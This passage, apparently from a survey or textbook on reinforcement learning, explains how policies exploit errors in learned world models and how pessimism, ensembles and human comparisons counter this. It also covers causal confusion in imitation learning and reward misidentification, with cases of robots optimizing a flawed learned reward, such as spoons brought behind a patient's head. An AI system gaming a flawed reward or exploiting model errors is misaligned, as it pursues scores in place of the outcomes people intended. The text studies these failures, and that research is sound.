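In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested whether building a more accurate model solves the problem. Designers train the model only to make its predictions fit the data, but then use it to earn reward. Lambert and colleagues call this difference in aims *objective mismatch*.

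They trained 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a moving cart and 2,400 for a simulated two-legged runner. They measured each model's accuracy by its likelihood, meaning how probable its predictions made the transitions that really occurred. Then they let a planner use the model and recorded the reward. A correlation of 1 would mean that reward rose in step with accuracy:

| Data used to measure accuracy | Correlation with reward, pole balancing | Correlation with reward, running |
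|---|---|---|
| From an expert controller | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Collected during learning | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Spread over all states | −0.06 | 0.19 |

In the pole task, the world model's accuracy over all states barely predicts reward. A competent controller never encounters most of those states while balancing the pole, so errors there are harmless, but a small error at a critical moment can ruin the plan.

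Lambert and colleagues then built such an error on purpose. They started with a model with which the planner earned a reward of 176 on the pole task. An automatic search changed only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. Ordinary training includes no such search, so the result doesn't show how often these errors arise, but it does show that a good accuracy score can't rule them out.

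Li and colleagues developed a way to find which of a model's errors change the outcome it predicts. They replace selected steps in a predicted sequence with what really happened and check whether the predicted outcome changes. This is a belief intervention on a single prediction. In one game of Pong, DIAMOND predicted that the ball would get past the opponent at step 66 and gave the agent a point it never scored. Correcting the prediction at step 61 removed the point. Li and colleagues did the same for 14 games in which the predicted and real scores differed after 100 steps. Correcting the predicted score took an average of 2.7 replacements per game when they started with the steps that had the largest effect on the outcome, and 6.0 when they started with the least accurate frames.

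Another option is to stop training the world model for accuracy. *DRILL* (2026) trains a video world model on the return that a policy earns after practising in it. This removes the mismatch but makes beliefs harder to separate from values. The task shapes the world model as well as the environment does, and an inaccurate prediction that leads to better policies would no longer count as a fault.

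### Rewards for states that cannot occur

Even a correct reward function can fail when the world model is wrong. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates this with a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each shot and earns 10 for an ordinary hit or 20 for a bullseye. The shape of the explosion shows the size of the reward.

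The world model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch of pixels around it. For some pixels of a target, this patch is too small to include the bullet arriving from below. The model therefore predicts that only part of the target explodes, which never happens in the real game.

The rules of the game don't determine how many points the image is worth, and no amount of data from real play would either. A reward function could give the image any value and still be correct for every state that can occur. If it gives 0, shooting appears to lose a point and gain nothing, so the agent has no reason to shoot. The agent would then seem not to want points, even though its rewards were correct for every real state.

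Talvitie's answer is 20, because this model produces the broken image when the ship has hit a bullseye. If a different faulty model produced the same image after a miss, the right answer would be different. So the reward depends on what the image stands for in this particular model. Talvitie finds this out by running the model and the real game side by side with the same actions, and training the reward function to give each predicted image the reward that the real game gave at that moment. In the experiments, the learned reward function produced good plans with a flawed model, while the game's own reward function could fail catastrophically.

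Like the misinformed robot's higher penalty for falling, this repair changes the rewards to make up for a mistaken belief. It is safer than the penalty because it applies to images that never occur in reality. But it is specific to one model's faults, so the designers would have to learn the rewards again after retraining the model.

The problem is now practical because many robot developers train policies inside video models and use another network to judge from the generated video whether the robot succeeded. That network regularly has to score physically impossible scenes.

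### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Learned simulators have become much more capable. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 inside a video model of Minecraft, using only recordings of play. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds without practising in the game, a task that takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An agent can evidently learn a long and complicated task inside an imperfect model, although we can't tell from its success alone how far the predicted returns exceeded the real ones.

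*Dream-MPC* (2026) measured that gap directly on one task, swinging up a two-part pendulum, and found it small in 30 test episodes. The paper suggests that the agent had little to exploit because it planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

Exploitation can still be severe when agents practise over long stretches. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy to control a team of five heroes in a strategy game with 206 units. The world model had only 0.66 million parameters, but each practice episode lasted 1,400 time steps. Kieto tested the policy in 60 real games after every update. In two runs, the policy repeatedly rose to about 30 wins and then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates.

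None of the measurements taken inside the model gave a useful warning. Across one collapse, the correlation between reward in the model and real wins was only 0.23. In the real games, kills and deaths fell together with wins, which showed that the policy was learning to stop fighting. The reward function partly rewards experience, and the model gave too much of it to heroes who stayed out of danger. Together with a penalty for dying, this made avoiding fights look like a good strategy.

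Kieto compensated for errors in the world model by changing the policy's rewards, which an onlooker might have blamed for its apparent timidity. Kieto first halved the reward for experience, because the model predicted too much of it. Together with some other reward adjustments, this raised the policy's win rate in real games from 6% to 34%. Kieto later removed the penalty for dying, which delayed the collapse by about ten updates in a separate test. These changes worked because Kieto judged the policy by real wins and could adjust the smaller rewards freely.

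Kieto also repaired the model itself by continually retraining it on the policy's own games. The original model predicted the right number of falling towers, an event that largely decides who wins, on the games it was first trained on. On games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times the real number. Its forecasts of the heroes' and towers' health 200 steps ahead were worse than assuming no change. Retraining reduced the tower ratio to 1.16.

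To measure the repair's effect, Kieto froze the old and retrained world models and trained the same policy in each, with the same rewards. The policy initially won 53% of its real games. After 40 updates, it won 49% of real games if trained in the old model and 58% if trained in the retrained one. Only the world model differed, so this is a belief intervention during training. The comparison used two runs per model and 600 test games for each. Most of Kieto's other results come from single runs against one opponent and count only games played from the one side of the map that ever wins.

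In robotics, several groups have found that video models are too optimistic. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) report that Cosmos-Predict 2, a widely used model, often shows a robot succeeding after a slightly wrong movement, such as a gripper closing just beside the object. They trained an improved version on near misses as well as successes, and on eight tasks its videos showed the correct outcome in 78% to 94% of cases. Li and colleagues tested a different kind of world model on a task in which a robot moves a cube, and it predicted success in 21 of 23 episodes that failed. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two robot world models overestimated success, especially for weaker policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike. In *HaWMPO*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), people who checked 50 generated clips judged 18 to be hallucinated.

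Search causes only part of this optimism. Robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them may predict success for almost any policy, even one that has not been optimized against it. Optimization can increase the optimism by favouring movements that the model wrongly predicts will succeed. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to measure the gap before and after training the policy in the model, as Kurutach and colleagues did for the swimming robot.

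Training in such models still helps on balance. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training real robot arms in a video model. An earlier method treats the model as if it were an accurate simulator. The new method retrains the model as the policy changes, and it starts many practice runs close to the critical moment so that errors have less time to build up.

| Robot arm | Success before training in a model | After the earlier method | After *WoVR* |
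|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Panda | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| AgileX Piper | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

Even the method that treated its model as reliable improved both arms, though its success rate stayed at 13.8% on a set of longer simulated tasks. *WoVR*'s advantage suggests that model errors had prevented much of the possible gain. But the two methods also use different video models, so part of the advantage may come from better video.

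### Goals that nobody wrote down

All these experiments depend on a computable reward function, which lets researchers score a plan in the world model, score it again in the real environment, and measure the difference. Nobody can do this for a language model working as an agent, because there is no formula for what it is trying to achieve. Its developers know which rewards they used in training, but the model may have learned different goals from them. If one of its plans turns out badly, researchers have no predicted return to compare with the result.

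The systems in these experiments also have separate components for beliefs and goals because their designers built them that way. In Tian and colleagues' planner, the components remain separate after training. The planner uses its world model to choose every action, so replacing the model immediately changes what it does. Kieto's policy uses the world model only during training. Afterwards it is a single network that turns observations into actions, so even a perfect world model would not change its play unless the policy was trained again.

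An investigator who had only the policy that had stopped fighting couldn't tell from its play whether it was mistaken about fighting or averse to it. The policy stores no estimate of how much experience a cautious hero earns, so, unlike the misinformed robot, it has no number to correct. Kieto could trace the behaviour to a false prediction because the world model was a separate program that could run alongside the real game from the same starting point. Developers of language models don't usually have such a program to examine, because what the model has learned about the world is in the same network as what it has learned to pursue.

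## Controlled experiments: remedies for model exploitation

Engineers can try to stop a policy from exploiting its world model by having it rely on the model for shorter stretches, changing the rewards, or correcting the predictions. Each remedy is also a rough test of where the fault lies, because if changing one part restores good behaviour, that part was probably at fault. The test can mislead, however: raising the penalty for falling kept the robot with the faulty world model off the bridge, even though the penalty was already correct.

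### Ensembles and short rollouts

An *ensemble* is a set of world models trained on the same data from different random starting settings. Its members make similar predictions where data are plentiful but tend to make different mistakes where data are scarce, so a policy that exploits one member's mistakes often fails in the others. A policy trained in all of them therefore gains less from the errors of any one, which is why an ensemble helped Kurutach and colleagues' swimming robot. Disagreement between members is also a common measure of epistemic uncertainty.

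Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, combined an ensemble with short practice runs, or *rollouts*. Their method, MBPO, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and record what happens.
2. Train the ensemble on the record.
3. Pick a recorded state at random and run the current policy from there for k steps in the model, with a randomly chosen member making each prediction. Do this many times.
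4. Train the policy on the results.

These rollouts are called *branched* because each one branches off from real experience. Earlier methods started rollouts at the beginning of the task, so practising the 500th step took 500 consecutive predictions, with errors compounding. A branched rollout can start from a recorded 499th step and reach the 500th with one prediction.

Janner and colleagues also derived a limit on how far a policy's true return can fall below its return in branched rollouts. Let ε be the model's error per step under the current policy, d the distance between the current policy and the one that gathered the data, h the effective horizon and r the largest possible reward. The limit simplifies to

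2r(h²γᵏd + hkε)

As rollouts get longer, the first term shrinks because the rollouts depend less on the states the old policy visited, and the second grows because the model has more chances to make errors. A more cautious version of the limit, with no assumption about how well the model generalizes, is lowest at k = 0, which means not using the model at all. But the model's measured error on new policies grew more slowly than in this version of the limit, especially with plenty of data.

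On a simulated one-legged hopper, the best schedule raised the rollout length from 1 to 15 steps during training, and keeping it at 1 preserved much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these produced worse policies, and with 500-step rollouts the policy couldn't learn effectively. With short rollouts, predicted and real returns were highly correlated, so the policy did not seem to be exploiting the model. The goal was the same throughout, which suggests that accumulated prediction errors caused the failure at 500 steps.

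A short model rollout stops after step k, so the agent needs a learned estimate of the return from the last state onwards. This estimate is much like those in Q-learning, and it can also be wrong.

### Penalizing uncertainty

MBPO keeps collecting real data, which can correct the model's errors. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent has only a fixed set of past data, such as a hospital's treatment records. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this reverses the usual advice that an agent should overrate actions it hasn't tried, so that it tries them and learns how good they are. An offline agent can't test actions, so it should underrate unfamiliar ones. Two methods from 2020 made this approach, called *pessimism*, standard for learned world models.

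Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u measures the model's uncertainty about what action a leads to in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning starts from the fact that a faulty world model acts like a bonus for every action whose consequences it overrates. Nobody can calculate the bonus without knowing the real environment, but a limit on the model's error gives a limit on the bonus. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and u is at least the share of probability that the model misplaces, then λ = γ/(1 − γ) is large enough. A policy's penalized return in the model is then never higher than its real return.

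Yu and colleagues also prove that the policy with the best penalized return falls short of any alternative by at most 2λ times the total discounted uncertainty that the alternative would encounter in the model. The shortfall is small if the data cover a good policy, but can be large if they don't.

At the bridge, the two outcomes differ by 30 points, so λ = 30 is large enough. Suppose the world model gives three bridges the same 0.9 chance of holding, which makes each crossing worth 7 before the penalty:

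| Bridge | True chance of holding | Uncertainty u | Penalized value of crossing | Robot's choice | True value of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound, little data | 0.2 | 0.7 | −14 | safe route | −14 |
| Sound, little data | 0.9 | 0.7 | −14 | safe route | 7 |
| Unsound, outdated data | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 | bridge | −14 |

The penalty protects the robot at the first bridge. At the second, it makes the robot give up a crossing worth 7 for a route worth 1, which shows how pessimism can hurt generalization. At the third, the model's prediction is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. This can happen when all the data date from before the bridge was damaged, because every member of an ensemble learns the same outdated figure. The members agree, so the penalty is small and the robot crosses. An onlooker might call the robot timid at the second bridge and reckless at the third, although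 its intended goals are the same at both.

The guarantee therefore depends on u being large wherever the model is badly wrong. Yu and colleagues set u to the largest spread that any ensemble member predicts for the next state, and acknowledge that this measure "lacks theoretical guarantees". *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) warns that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often lead to worse performance and weak generalization.

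*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. If any two ensemble members' predictions for an action differ by more than a set amount, the method treats the action as unknown. In the model, an unknown action leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. Unlike MOPO, this design does not let a policy take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states. The code may have worked differently, since *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the released version contains no HALT state.

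Both methods compensate for a belief error by altering the reward. MOPO changes how the agent scores the world model's predictions without changing the predictions themselves. MOReL also adds a false prediction, that unknown actions lead to HALT, but the agent avoids HALT because of its low reward. These changes are better targeted than a higher penalty for every fall, because they disappear where the ensemble is confident. But neither improves the robot's estimate of whether the bridge will hold.

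### What pessimism gained and cost

Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, which has no penalty, on 12 datasets from three simulated robots. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, MOPO averaged 37 and MBPO 24, and MOPO did better on 11 of the 12 datasets. Even with the penalty, the agent could learn behaviour that was not in the data. When the researchers took data from a robot learning to run and rewarded jumping instead, MOPO earned a total reward of 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best episode in the data.

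Kidambi and colleagues tracked real performance during training. Without safeguards, real performance often collapsed after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. With MOReL, it rose almost steadily, and the return in the pessimistic model never went far above the real return. Returns were between 35% and 73% lower when the data came from an untrained policy instead of a partly trained one. Pessimism may have caused some of that loss, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of poorer data.

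The penalty can be too weak or too strong. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to walk at a commanded speed. With the penalty weight λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the model, but outside the model the robot collided with things or failed to walk. With λ at 2 or above, it often stood still. A value of 1 worked. The same approach produced a walking policy for the physical robot from about an hour of recorded movement, without a physics simulator.

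A remedy for belief errors caused the motionless robot's value failure. The robot's original reward still favoured walking, but the penalty outweighed it. An investigator who saw only the robot might conclude that its designers had forgotten to reward movement. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated the setup and found the same trade-off. A higher λ brought the predicted reward closer to the reward in a physics simulator, but lowered the predicted task reward.

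### Training against the worst case

Another approach drops the uncertainty estimate and makes the world model an opponent. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, start with the set M of all world models that fit the recorded data about as well as the best one. They then look for the policy π that solves

max over π of [ min over T in M of J_T(π) ]

This is a two-player game in which the policy is trained to raise its return and the model is trained to lower that return while still fitting the data. In practice, training alternates between improving the policy and making the model's predictions less favourable to it. The data constrain the model only in recorded situations, so it can learn to predict bad outcomes for unfamiliar actions.

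Suppose the data on one bridge are consistent with any chance of holding between 0.2 and 0.95. The model player picks 0.2, and the robot takes the safe route. For a well-documented bridge, the range might be 0.88 to 0.92. Crossing is then worth 6.4 even in the worst case, so the robot crosses. If the true environment belongs to M, no policy does worse in reality than in its worst case over M. This condition can fail when the data are outdated, because they can give the same narrow range for a bridge that has since been damaged.

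Unlike MOPO, which gives the agent a false reward, this method deliberately gives it a false belief. This makes accidents harder to diagnose, because the world model no longer contains the system's best guess about the world. An engineer who inspects it after an accident can't easily tell an unintended error from a danger the method added.

### Perfect predictions that made things worse

Offline model-based reinforcement learning can fail even when the world model makes no prediction errors. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving everything else unchanged. MOPO and similar methods then failed completely on most of the tasks.

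The cause was the short rollouts. If every rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts five steps, the agent can reach states exactly five steps from the nearest recorded state only at the end of a rollout. It never acts from these *edge-of-reach* states, so it never corrects its estimates of their value, yet it uses those estimates to update its estimates for earlier states. Training favours actions that lead to the most overrated edge-of-reach states, and the overestimation spreads to earlier states, as it does in Q-learning.

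The rewards confirm that the model's predictions did not inflate the agent's value estimates. Rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain those estimates, but even in the learned model they stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true rewards. In a simple test environment, correcting the value estimates only at the edge-of-reach states was enough to fix the problem.

This belief intervention had an unexpected result because the agent's belief error was in its estimate of future reward, which it stores outside the world model. Uncertainty penalties had been hiding the error by steering the agent away from states it overrated. Perfect predictions have no uncertainty, so the penalty fell to zero and no longer kept the agent away from those states. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties had mainly been fixing this problem, although their designers credited them with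 fixing model errors. Sims and colleagues propose lowering the value estimates directly, which still works with a perfect model.

The finding weakens the case that model exploitation explains failures on these offline benchmarks. It doesn't account for Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agents, which survived much longer in the model than in the game.

### Methods since 2025

Many recent methods keep pessimism in some form. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the generic remedy as r − λu, the reward minus a penalty for uncertainty. *WOMBET* (2026) applies the penalty while planning, to generate training data that can be reused for a related task. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout when it reaches unfamiliar states, which is equivalent to MOReL's absorbing state with a reward of 0. Ensembles are harder to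 keep as models grow. Ding describes a pessimistic method for world models based on diffusion, a technique common in image and video generation. The method uses a different measure of uncertainty because training several such models would take too much compute.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) challenges the need for a penalty. Its method, NEUBAY, trains 100 small world models and treats each as a way the world might be. Each rollout takes place in one model, and the policy has a memory, so it can infer during the rollout which kind of world it is in. The policy learns to do well on average across the 100 models rather than in the worst one.

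The simplest example has two slot machines. The data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. With a strong enough penalty, an agent always plays the first machine, however good the second is. The NEUBAY agent tries the second machine for a while and then settles on the better one. It loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if the second is better. The agent corrects its belief after deployment, which works well for slot machines but not for a bridge, where a failed first trial may leave no chance to try again.

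NEUBAY also goes against the advice to keep rollouts short. It continues each one until the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data, typically for 64 to 512 steps. It does this to rely less on the value estimate at the end of the rollout. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256. When the researchers lowered the disagreement threshold to a level that 10% of the recorded data exceeded, the average score on the 12 robot datasets fell from 80 to 23 and the agents greatly overestimated their returns. This fits Sims and colleagues' explanation. Janner and colleagues' agent was less exposed to the problem because it kept gathering real data that could correct its estimates.

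Ni and colleagues then added the penalty back, with everything else unchanged:

| Penalty strength λ | Average score on 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 |
| 1 | 73.1 |
| 5 | 57.4 |

On average, a weak penalty made almost no difference and a strong one hurt performance. The effect varied widely between datasets, and on one hopper dataset a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. The best pessimistic method in the comparison averaged 83.6, slightly more than NEUBAY. On a set of maze tasks, the best pessimistic method that uses a world model scored 65, while NEUBAY scored 29. The case for dropping pessimism is strongest when the data come from poor policies, because the best actions are then likely to be unfamiliar.

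All these scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would perform in practice. Researchers commonly choose settings such as λ by testing policies in the true environment, which an engineer with only past data can't do. Ni and colleagues chose two settings this way for each dataset.

### Asking people what is realistic

RENEW, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues published in July 2026, corrects the predictions themselves. It relies on people's ability to recognize impossible events, such as a robot passing through a wall, even if they couldn't drive the robot through a maze.

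Developers often train AI systems on human comparisons. A person sees two attempts at a task and picks the better one, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred attempt a higher score. RENEW uses the same procedure but asks which of two imagined sequences is more realistic, and the answers train the world model. For a sequence σ of states and actions, the model's log-likelihood is

ℓ(σ) = Σ log T(s′ | s, a)

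where the sum runs over the steps in the sequence and T gives the model's transition probabilities. The predicted probability that a person finds σ₀ more realistic than σ₁ is

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀)))

Training adjusts the world model to make the answers people actually gave more probable. Suppose a robot drives at a wall, and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to passing through and 0.3 to staying put. For a single step, the formula reduces to a ratio, so the predicted probability that a person will find staying put more realistic is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or one third. If the person chooses staying put, training shifts probability to it from passing through.

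The wording of the question determines whether people's answers correct the model's error or make it worse. In one of the paper's examples, two imagined robots go from the same start to the same goal in a maze. One takes seven steps along the corridors, and the other takes three by cutting through a wall. A person asked which robot did better at the task may well choose the faster one. A reward model trained on that answer would reward walking through walls, adding a value error to the existing belief error. If asked which sequence is more realistic, the same person would choose the slower robot, and that answer would correct the belief.

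Most imagined steps are already right, so asking about random ones wastes effort. RENEW starts from a trained ensemble and chooses starting states in proportion to the members' disagreement there. It collects comparisons of single steps from those states, retrains the models, measures the disagreement again and repeats. In the main test, each ensemble member had first learned from 500 observed steps in a maze. The researchers then spent 1,600 comparisons on either random states or the states RENEW chose:

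| Maze size | Correct predictions before | After random comparisons | After RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Choosing questions selectively instead of at random can also protect what the model has already learned. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 100,000 comparisons from random states made a pretrained model slightly worse, while the same number chosen by RENEW reduced its error by about a third. But in two simple control tasks with continuous states, random questions gave better results when each question compared two candidates. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that disagreement between members is a less reliable sign of error in such tasks.

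Comparisons are an inefficient substitute for observations because each one shows only which of two predictions is closer to the truth, not what actually happened. A world model trained from scratch needed about a million randomly chosen comparisons to match one trained on 1,000 observed steps. RENEW is therefore most useful for repairing an existing model when new observations would be dangerous or impossible to collect.

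In these experiments, a program that knew the true dynamics gave every answer, always choosing the prediction closer to the truth, whereas human annotators would make mistakes. The environments were small puzzles and simple control tasks. The researchers measured prediction accuracy and uncertainty, but not the real return of a policy trained in the repaired model. In the 10 × 10 mazes, the repair reduced wrong predictions from one in eight to about one in 36. A planner needs only one well-placed false gap in a wall to find an impossible shortcut, so a large gain in accuracy could bring a much smaller gain in performance.

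RENEW also shares a weakness with the uncertainty penalty. It queries people most often about states where the ensemble disagrees, so it will seldom query them about an error that all the members share. If asked, a person would notice a shared error about walls, but not the misinformed robot's error about the bridge. A safe crossing and a fall both look realistic, and neither shows that the bridge's chance of holding is 0.2 rather than 0.9.

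## Controlled experiments: agents that mistake a correlate for a cause

If two features nearly always occur together in the training data, every member of an ensemble can learn to rely on the wrong one. *Causal confusion* means acting on a feature that merely accompanied the right action in training as if it were the reason for that action. The error stays hidden until the two features stop occurring together, which often happens only when the system starts choosing its own actions.

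### The brake light

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe two identical networks that learn to drive by *behavioural cloning*. Each network learns to predict what an expert driver does in each situation, then acts on its own predictions. The first sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. The second sees the same images with the dashboard covered, and it learns to brake for pedestrians. Both predict the expert's recorded actions well, but only the second can drive.

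An example with invented numbers shows why training favours the light. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 frames and 10 stops, the driver brakes for 30 frames at each stop, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A network that copies the light makes two mistakes per stop, one when braking begins and one when it ends, so it is right 98% of the time. A network that bases its braking on pedestrians but gets one frame in 20 wrong is right 95% of the time. But on the road, the light comes on only if the network brakes, and the first network brakes only if the light is on, so it never brakes.

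This network would still score 98% on held-out recordings, because the expert was driving in those too.

A causal graph of this problem has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. One arrow runs from the pedestrian to the driver's current action, and another runs from the driver's previous action to the light. No arrow runs from the light to the current action, but the two have a common cause, called a *confounder*. The pedestrian who made the driver brake a moment ago, and so turned on the light, is usually still in the road, so the light predicts braking very well. When the network takes over the driving, its own actions control the light, so the light no longer indicates when to brake, although the pedestrian still does.

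Extra information can therefore make an imitator worse. De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They showed some imitators the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. All the imitators had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, they played worse than the others even though they predicted the expert's moves better.

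De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's results from a realistic driving game, where some networks could see the car's recent path:

| Network's input | Prediction error on held-out driving | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

A cloned driving policy has no reward function to inspect, so an engineer has to find the fault by changing one input at a time. If the car brakes on an empty road when the engineer switches on the light, and drives on when a pedestrian appears and the light is off, then the light controls the braking. Someone who saw only the car driving straight at the pedestrian might think it was indifferent to people.

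### Searching for the right causes

De Haan and colleagues' remedy begins by training a policy for every possible answer to the question of which features matter. With n features there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs, because each feature may or may not be a cause of the expert's action. Let X be the list of features and G a list of n ones and zeros that marks the supposed causes. At each training step, the method draws a random G and trains a single network to predict the expert's action from

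[X ⊙ G, G]

where ⊙ means multiplying the lists item by item, so that the excluded features become zero. After training, an engineer can set G to any graph, and the network will act as if only those features mattered.

The recordings can't show which graph is right, so the next step is to gather new evidence in one of two ways:

- **Policy execution.** The system runs the policy for one graph, records the total reward, and repeats this with others. It estimates how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward, and increasingly tries the graphs that these estimates favour.
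- **Expert queries.** The system finds situations in which the policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do there, and favours the graphs whose policies match the answers.

Scoring features separately keeps the search manageable, since 30 features already give over a billion graphs.

Both methods identified the true causes in the two control tasks. Policy execution needed only tens of trial runs. DAgger, the standard remedy, repeatedly asks the expert to label situations the imitator has reached. It needed hundreds of queries on one task and tens of thousands on the other to reach similar rewards. In two of the video games, policy execution brought performance back to the level of an imitator that had never seen the previous action, and it improved performance in the third. Expert queries didn't help in the video games.

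The method needs features that each describe one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the features of one task, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Policy execution requires someone to score the runs, and on a real road some candidate policies would ignore pedestrians. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids expert queries by choosing the state in which the system starts. It proves that, under certain assumptions, its method never hides a feature that influences the expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses only imitators that repeat the previous action, but its method works from recordings alone.

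Causal confusion remains common in robots. Many now run on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes robots that carry out the task they associate with a camera view instead of the one they were told to do, which an onlooker might call disobedience. *CofactVLA* (2026) tests for this fault by predicting how the robot would move without an instruction. If that movement is much the same as the one predicted with the instruction, the scene is overriding the instruction. The method then uses the difference between the two predictions to strengthen the instruction's influence.

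In other cases, engineers can repair the data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot trained to take a book from a shelf by pulling it horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls usually occurred against a white background, and the robot learned to use the colour as a cue. One diagnostic method attributed the robot's failures to the stacked book, which was present during them but didn't cause them. Another method, Cupid, traced the failures to the demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white. Rebalancing the data accordingly gave a success rate of 84%.

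*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews several forms of causal confusion and finds that each has needed its own fix, with none shown to work on another. Asking the expert online is a more general remedy, but it takes substantial resources. The paper also notes a dispute over whether these failures are really causal confusion or only a kind of distribution shift. The answer affects which fix to use, because more varied demonstrations can help with distribution shift. In the system the paper studies, however, copying an input solves the imitation problem exactly, so more data of the same kind would never remove that shortcut.

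### Rewards learned from comparisons

A reward model can also mistake a correlate for a cause, and the error then becomes part of the system's goals. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied this with three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They used each task's known true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons between pairs of attempts. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained one robot on the reward model and another, as a baseline, on the true reward.

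| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robots did optimize the learned reward. On the feeding task, the robot trained on that reward scored 277 by it, while the robot that was much more successful at the task scored only 124. Tien and colleagues use the term *reward misidentification* for cases where a learned reward predicts preferences well but leads to bad behaviour when a policy optimizes it.

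The feeding robot's error arose because the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front in nearly all the attempts. Suppose +10 means a spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth and −10 means one 10 centimetres behind it. In front of the face, a lower number always means a closer spoon. The reward model learned to reward lower numbers instead of shorter distances, so it gave its highest scores to spoons behind the patient's head. Almost none of the comparisons included such a position, but optimization led the robot there.

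Tien and colleagues then found that removing irrelevant features greatly improved the reaching robot, which had learned to spin because fast joint movement correlated with slightly higher rewards in the data. It didn't help the feeding robot, whose reward model had misused a relevant feature. Errors in the comparisons made the robots much worse but hardly affected the reward models' test accuracy, and some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse robots than others with 98.5%. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A robot with the same limited view but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. Adding a penalty for entering states unlike those in the training data made performance worse, because the robot learned to exploit the penalty too.

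A reward model starts as a set of beliefs about which attempts people prefer. Once a robot trains on it, those beliefs become the robot's standard for ranking outcomes, so a mistaken belief about what people value becomes one of the robot's values. The feeding robot may locate the spoon and predict exactly where each movement will take it, so correcting its beliefs about the world would not fix the problem. Its developers would have to collect comparisons that show spoons behind heads, refit the reward model and retrain the robot.

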